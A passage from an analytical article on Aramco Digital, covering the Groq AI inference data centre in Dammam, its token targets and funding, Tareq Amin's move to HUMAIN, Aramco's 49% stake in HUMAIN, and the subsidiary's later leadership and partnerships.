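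Ismail (2024) uses both names in *Aramco Digital, Groq partner to deploy AI in Saudi Arabia*, calling NourOS the operating system and Norous the model. They are probably the same product, since the names are anagrams and the two systems do the same things. Ismail's description of Norous also matches Arab News' almost word for word, so the two articles are not independent evidence of a separate model. There are no reported sales of the product to outside companies.

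Metabrain, a separate system, belonged to the parent company. Aramco (2024) announced it on 4 March 2024 as a language model based on 90 years of company data. According to Walt, it had 250 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and could predict output and drilling speeds. Aramco's engineers used it. Aramco had good reason not to sell a model trained on data from its own wells, unlike an office assistant, which an outside company might buy.

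### The Groq data centre

The AI data centre in Dammam was the largest project that Aramco Digital and a partner are known to have put into operation under Amin. The partner was Groq, a Silicon Valley company that designs the Language Processing Unit (LPU), a chip for inference, which means running trained AI models. A language model writes its answer one token (roughly a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters for each token. Most AI chips keep the parameters in separate memory and lose time fetching them, whereas an LPU has its memory on the same chip as its calculating circuits.

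The design gives fast answers, but each chip holds only a small part of a large model, so Groq spreads the model across many LPUs. The number of LPUs is therefore not comparable with a number of Nvidia chips. LPUs are also unsuitable for training, so the centre could run Saudi Arabia's Arabic models but not create new ones.

Aramco Digital and Groq signed a memorandum of understanding at the LEAP conference in March 2024. In September Groq (2024) announced a partnership to build the world's largest inference data centre. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, said the centre would start with 19,000 LPUs by the end of the year and might grow to 200,000, according to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*. Aramco would pay, and Ross put the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

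Groq flew the equipment to Saudi Arabia in December. Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) says the company brought the cluster online in eight days. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that staff spent the holiday season building and configuring it, so the eight-day figure may not cover all of the work. At LEAP in February 2025, Ross confirmed that 19,000 LPUs were running, which matched the first stage of the plan. By then, Groq was serving customers worldwide from Dammam.

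Amin appeared with Ross at the conference. Middle East AI News was already describing Amin as Aramco Digital's former chief executive, three months before HUMAIN's launch. Mobile World Live's *Groq opens largest AI inferencing centre in ME* (2025), which relied on that report, also described him that way.

### The token targets

The companies' targets for the centre's output do not all agree. Groq promised billions of tokens a day by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions a day by 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* gave targets of 5.28 million tokens a second for 2024 and 53 million a second for 2025. The 2025 figure is about 4.6 trillion tokens a day, several times more than "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean.

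The gap might be the difference between capacity and use, though neither company gave this explanation. A centre able to produce 53 million tokens a second would produce about 460 billion a day if it were in use a tenth of the time.

The tokens-per-second targets do fit the planned number of chips. If the first 19,000 LPUs produced 5.28 million tokens a second, each would produce about 278. The table applies that rate to the other targets, including the two Ismail reported, 25 million a second by the end of March 2025 and eventually a billion.

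| Target date | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | LPUs needed at 278 tokens a second each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2024 | 5.28 million | 456 billion | 19,000 |
| End of March 2025 | 25 million | 2.2 trillion | 90,000 |
| 2025 | 53 million | 4.6 trillion | 191,000 |
| No date | 1 billion | 86 trillion | 3.6 million |

The 2025 target would need close to the 200,000 LPUs that Ross had mentioned. The March target looks much harder, because Groq had 19,000 LPUs running in February and would have needed nearly five times as many within weeks. A chip's output also depends on the size of the model and how many requests it handles at once, so Groq could have come closer by running smaller models. There seems to be no published measurement of the centre's actual output.

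In Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work*, Groq's chief revenue officer, Ian Andrew, gave a rough figure of more than 3.5 million LPUs during 2025. Processing a billion tokens a second would require close to that number, so he may have been describing the long-term plan. A centre of that size would use more than 600 megawatts of power. The $1.5 billion that Groq announced in February would come to about $430 per LPU, which is implausibly little to cover each chip and its share of the racks, cooling and building. Computer Weekly also noted that the partners had stopped promising the largest inference centre in the world.

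### Who committed the $1.5 billion

Groq said Saudi Arabia had committed the $1.5 billion for more of Groq's equipment. Sophia and Nellis (2025), in *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*, reported that Groq would receive the money during 2025 to expand the Dammam centre, and that it had the American export licences needed to ship the chips there.

Other accounts name different sources for the money. The Circuit's *Saudi LEAP conference chalks up $14.9 billion in new investments* (2025) describes it as Groq's own investment. The Saudi technology ministry (MCIT) attributes it to Groq and Aramco Digital together in *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025), and Middle East AI News at first called it a combined investment by Aramco and Groq.

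Groq's version is the most convincing. Investors had valued the company at $2.8 billion the previous August, when it raised $640 million, so it could hardly have spent $1.5 billion of its own money on one country. Computer Weekly names Aramco as the source of the money and reports Andrew as saying that it came on top of what Groq had already spent there. Most likely, the Aramco group promised to pay Groq for computing capacity, not to buy shares in it. Neither side published a contract, so it is unclear which Aramco company would pay, or on what conditions.

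Groq does not seem to have received all the money up front. Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders* cites a report that Groq was trying to raise $300 million to $500 million to carry out its Saudi contracts. The article names Aramco Digital as the source of the commitment. Groq expected about $500 million in revenue from its Saudi business in 2025.

In July, TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025) reported that Groq had lowered its forecast for the year from $2 billion to $500 million. Industry sources thought the Saudi deal had probably been delayed. The cut is the same size as the Saudi commitment, but the remaining $500 million could still include Saudi payments. Saudi Arabia had meanwhile begun importing chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Aramco later planned to transfer AI assets to HUMAIN.

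## Amin's move to HUMAIN and Aramco Digital under his successors

PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to sell AI, from computing power to finished applications. The crown prince chairs the company, and Amin became its chief executive that month, according to his Milken Institute profile.

The date Amin stopped running Aramco Digital is less certain. The simplest reading is May, but one trade site had already called him the company's former chief executive in February, when the Groq data centre opened. Nabil Al-Nuaim was chief executive by 29 May.

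### HUMAIN's four layers

HUMAIN divides its business into data centres, cloud, data and models, and applications. Each layer runs on the one before it. For example, if a bank wanted an Arabic assistant for its staff, HUMAIN could sell it an application that uses HUMAIN's language model, which would run in HUMAIN's cloud on chips in its data centre. The bank could also rent only the computing and bring its own software.

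HUMAIN's design includes two of Amin's six units at Aramco Digital, which were cloud, and data and AI. Connectivity, cybersecurity and sustainability have no layer of their own. HUMAIN's data centre layer had no matching unit at Aramco Digital, though the Groq site became the largest project of Amin's tenure there. HUMAIN therefore looks much more like an expansion of his final work at Aramco Digital than the industrial marketplace he described in 2023.

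HUMAIN's applications layer includes HUMAIN ONE, an "agentic" operating system launched in October 2025, meaning it carries out tasks for the user as well as answering questions. It runs on ALLaM, an Arabic large language model. Amin had presented much the same idea at Aramco Digital as Nour OS, but there is no evidence that HUMAIN reused the earlier software.

HUMAIN wants 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, about five times the power that Groq's most ambitious plan for Saudi Arabia would have needed. It also planned to install 200 megawatts of equipment from the American chip company Qualcomm in 2026.

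### Partners and staff

Groq partly followed Amin to HUMAIN. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* lists it as a partner in HUMAIN ONE, alongside the consultancy EY and the software company Replit. Groq could do this without leaving Aramco, and its chips in Dammam could serve both companies' customers. Qualcomm also worked with both groups. Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* describes a programme that Aramco ran with Qualcomm and a Saudi research agency, in which six start-ups developed AI tools for industry.

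It is unclear which colleagues, if any, moved with Amin. HUMAIN could also draw staff from the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, PIF's older AI company, which PIF had transferred to HUMAIN by October 2025.

### The term sheet of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco announced that they had signed a non-binding term sheet outlining a deal in which Aramco would take "a significant minority stake" in HUMAIN and PIF would keep the majority. Both would contribute AI assets, capabilities and staff. The deal still depended on final contracts, regulatory approval and other customary conditions, according to PIF (2025).

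Two days later, Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) prematurely reported that Aramco had "acquired" the stake. But it correctly described a broader trend of Gulf governments turning to their oil companies to help pay for national AI companies. Abu Dhabi's state oil company was doing similar work with its own country's leading AI company.

The announcement did not specify the size of the stake, the assets, a price or a timetable. Middle East AI News named Aramco Digital and the Groq data centre as relevant assets, but this was its own interpretation, and it noted that neither owner had provided details. Whether the data centre is included matters for the $1.5 billion promised to Groq. If the data centre moved to HUMAIN, the duty to pay for its expansion might move too, or Aramco might still pay while HUMAIN sold the computing.

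The annual report for 2025 still called the term sheet non-binding, and the chairman's letter in it referred to combining only "certain" AI assets. In March 2026 Aramco reported that its plans to buy the stake were progressing.

### The deal closes

PIF and Aramco completed the deal on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN and PIF owns 51%. Aramco is contributing about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus "AI, compute, and digital assets", as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Both owners will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026).

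The cash goes to HUMAIN, not to PIF for existing shares. If Aramco had contributed only cash, the price would value HUMAIN at about $5.4 billion after the deal (SAR 9.9 billion divided by 0.49). The assets Aramco also contributed raise that figure, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. If the assets were worth $1 billion, the implied value would be about $7.4 billion. PIF's governor chairs Aramco's board, so the two sides were not fully independent, and the price is weaker evidence of HUMAIN's worth than a price paid by an outside investor would be.

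Aramco can easily afford the cash contribution. Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026) gives Aramco's free cash flow for the third quarter as $28.2 billion, about eleven times that amount. But the contribution is larger than the $1.9 billion digital investment that Aramco planned in 2023.

The joint statement left Aramco Digital's future unclear. It did not name the subsidiary that holds the 49% or specify whether the Groq site was among the assets. "Compute" could mean Groq's chips or Aramco's own AI computers, whose capacity the company says it expanded tenfold in 2025. PIF's Yazeed Al-Humied also spoke of combining the two owners' "AI portfolio of investments", which might include shares in other companies. Aramco's venture funds had backed several, including the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the American computing provider Together AI.

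A transfer of the entire subsidiary seems unlikely. Aramco Digital had appointed a new chief executive earlier in the year and was still signing deals in its own name two months before the closing. Aramco could hand over the Groq site, or some AI staff, and keep the rest of the company.

Aramco also expects to buy computing from HUMAIN for industrial applications. Eighteen months after HUMAIN's launch, Amin was again running a company that relied on Aramco for money and business. He also wanted outside investors. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, reported in September that Amin was hiring a team to prepare a share listing, which he hoped to achieve in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. PIF was short of cash and pressing the companies it had created to rely less on state money. Aramco's contribution eases the burden on PIF but does little to make HUMAIN independent of the state,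 which owns nearly all of Aramco.

### Al-Nuaim and AlTahini

Aramco Digital replaced Amin with Al-Nuaim, a manager from its parent, Saudi Aramco. Al-Nuaim had presented the subsidiary at its launch in 2023. He was its chief executive by 29 May 2025, when Arab News' *Aramco Digital, LTIMindtree launch NextEra* (2025) gave him that title. No earlier announcement seems to give the date of his appointment.

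Ashraf AlTahini succeeded Nabil Al-Nuaim in 2026. AlTahini was already on Aramco Digital's board and had overseen its business units as business executive president. Before that he ran Aramco's main research centre for oil and gas production and its Upstream Digital Center, which brings digital tools to exploration and production. He has a doctorate in petroleum and geological engineering, according to People Matters' *Aramco Digital Appoints Dr. Ashraf AlTahini as CEO succeeding Nabil Al-Nuaim*.

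Unlike Amin, who knew how to build mobile networks but had to learn what an oil company needed, AlTahini knows Aramco's wells and the people who run them. This should help him sell to the parent company, but it is less obviously useful for winning customers elsewhere or running a national radio network.

The company also began to describe its work more narrowly. It now speaks of "industrial AI" and lists industrial digital platforms, connectivity infrastructure and services for large organisations. AlTahini wants to "translate capabilities into tangible outcomes", a more modest aim than building the Google of the Middle East. The list does not include the huge AI data centres that were central to Amin's last year, and HUMAIN has taken up that business.

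This was partly a return to the original plan, because Aramco had always meant the subsidiary to serve industry. The subsidiary also had to keep offering connectivity if it wanted to use its 450 MHz licence.

### NextEra and the agreements of 2026

NextEra is Aramco Digital's joint venture with LTIMindtree, an Indian technology services company with more than 84,000 staff. NextEra sells cloud services, automation, software engineering and managed services, in which an outside company runs a client's IT systems for a fee. This work requires trained staff far more than masts or chips. The venture planned to set up delivery centres and work with Saudi universities to find those staff.

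Al-Nuaim became chairman, and LTIMindtree supplied the chief executive, Dina Aboonoq. The venture and HUMAIN launched in the same month. Work on the venture probably began under Amin, because companies rarely negotiate a joint venture in a few weeks and its services resemble those of his customer solutions unit. The launch announcement does not give the partners' shares, a revenue target or a first customer.

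More deals followed around the LEAP conference in September 2026. Aramco Digital and Avathon (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" to build industrial AI that Saudi Arabia would control. Avathon would contribute software for physical AI, meaning systems that monitor or operate machinery, and Aramco Digital would contribute industrial experience. The next day, Gulf Daily News' *ServiceNow, Aramco Digital sign AI transformation agreement* (2026) reported a "Collaboration Agreement" with ServiceNow, an American company whose software handles routine office processes such as IT requests. TradeArabia's *Aramco expands cybersecurity, AI partnerships at LEAP 2026* (2026), which described the announcements by Aramco and its subsidiary as a mixture of memorandums of understanding and agreements, indicates that cybersecurity was still part of the group's plans.

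It is hard to tell from their names how legally binding the September deals are. A collaboration agreement can require a company to buy software, or only to hold meetings. The table includes the HUMAIN deal for comparison.

| Deal | Announced or reported | Form | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextEra | 29 May 2025 | Joint venture company | Yes, the partners have formed it |
| HUMAIN term sheet | 28 October 2025 | Non-binding term sheet | No |
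| Avathon | 1 September 2026 | "Strategic partnership" | Unclear |
| ServiceNow | 2 September 2026 | "Collaboration Agreement" | Unclear |
| Other LEAP deals | September 2026 | MoUs and agreements | MoUs usually not; agreements unclear |
| HUMAIN stake | 1 November 2026 | Completed share deal | Yes |

Even a binding deal may produce little. NextEra has a board and a chief executive, which is more than most of Aramco Digital's earlier partnerships had, but it could still have few clients.

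### The $5.3 billion of technology value

Aramco reports that technology was worth $5.3 billion to it in 2025. This figure covers the whole group and mostly concerns oil and gas operations, so it is not Aramco Digital's income.

Aramco calls the measure Technology Realized Value. It counts the improvement over a baseline, which is the cost or revenue Aramco would expect without a given technology. The improvement can be lower operating costs, avoided capital spending or extra revenue. For instance, one of Aramco's AI tools helps steer the drill through oil-bearing rock and has cut the average drilling time by two days per well. If a rig cost $50,000 a day (a made-up price) and Aramco used the tool on 200 wells, it would record $20 million of value, all from savings rather than income.

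A third party verifies the figures, which gives some protection against careless or inflated sums. But the result still depends on the baseline, and no one can observe what Aramco would have spent without the tool. Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) says that the value does not increase profit by an equal amount and that not all of it becomes cash.

AI accounted for $2.6 billion of the 2025 total, or 49%. This is unrelated to Aramco's cash contribution to HUMAIN, which is also $2.6 billion. The other $2.7 billion came from other technologies, including ones for recycling drilling fluid and turning heavy oil into petrochemicals. The total was $2 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, which makes $11.3 billion over three years.

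Some of the AI gains come from well-defined trials. Al-Eqtisadiah describes one at the Fadhili gas plant, where from October 2024 to April 2025 Aramco tested a system that learned by trial and error how to adjust the gas treatment. The system cut steam and purifying chemical use by 10% to 15% and energy use by about 5%, and the plant then adopted it permanently. Such results are good evidence that Aramco uses AI effectively in its own plants.

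These figures cover technologies that Aramco owns and has deployed in its own operations, so they are not evidence of Aramco Digital's sales. Software that the subsidiary sold to an outside factory, for example, would not count. Aramco Digital may have helped with some of the internal projects, but Aramco does not divide the total by subsidiary. Aramco executives have still used the figure to promote their wider AI plans. Nasser mentioned the $11.3 billion when the HUMAIN deal closed, and Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, another executive, repeated the 2025 figure at a conference, as Arab News reported in December 2026.

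Aramco Digital does not appear to have published its own accounts. Its parent reports results for two operating segments, one for exploration and production and one for refining, chemicals and sales, and shows corporate functions separately. Those totals do not show the subsidiary's revenue, its profit or loss, or the share of its sales that comes from Aramco.
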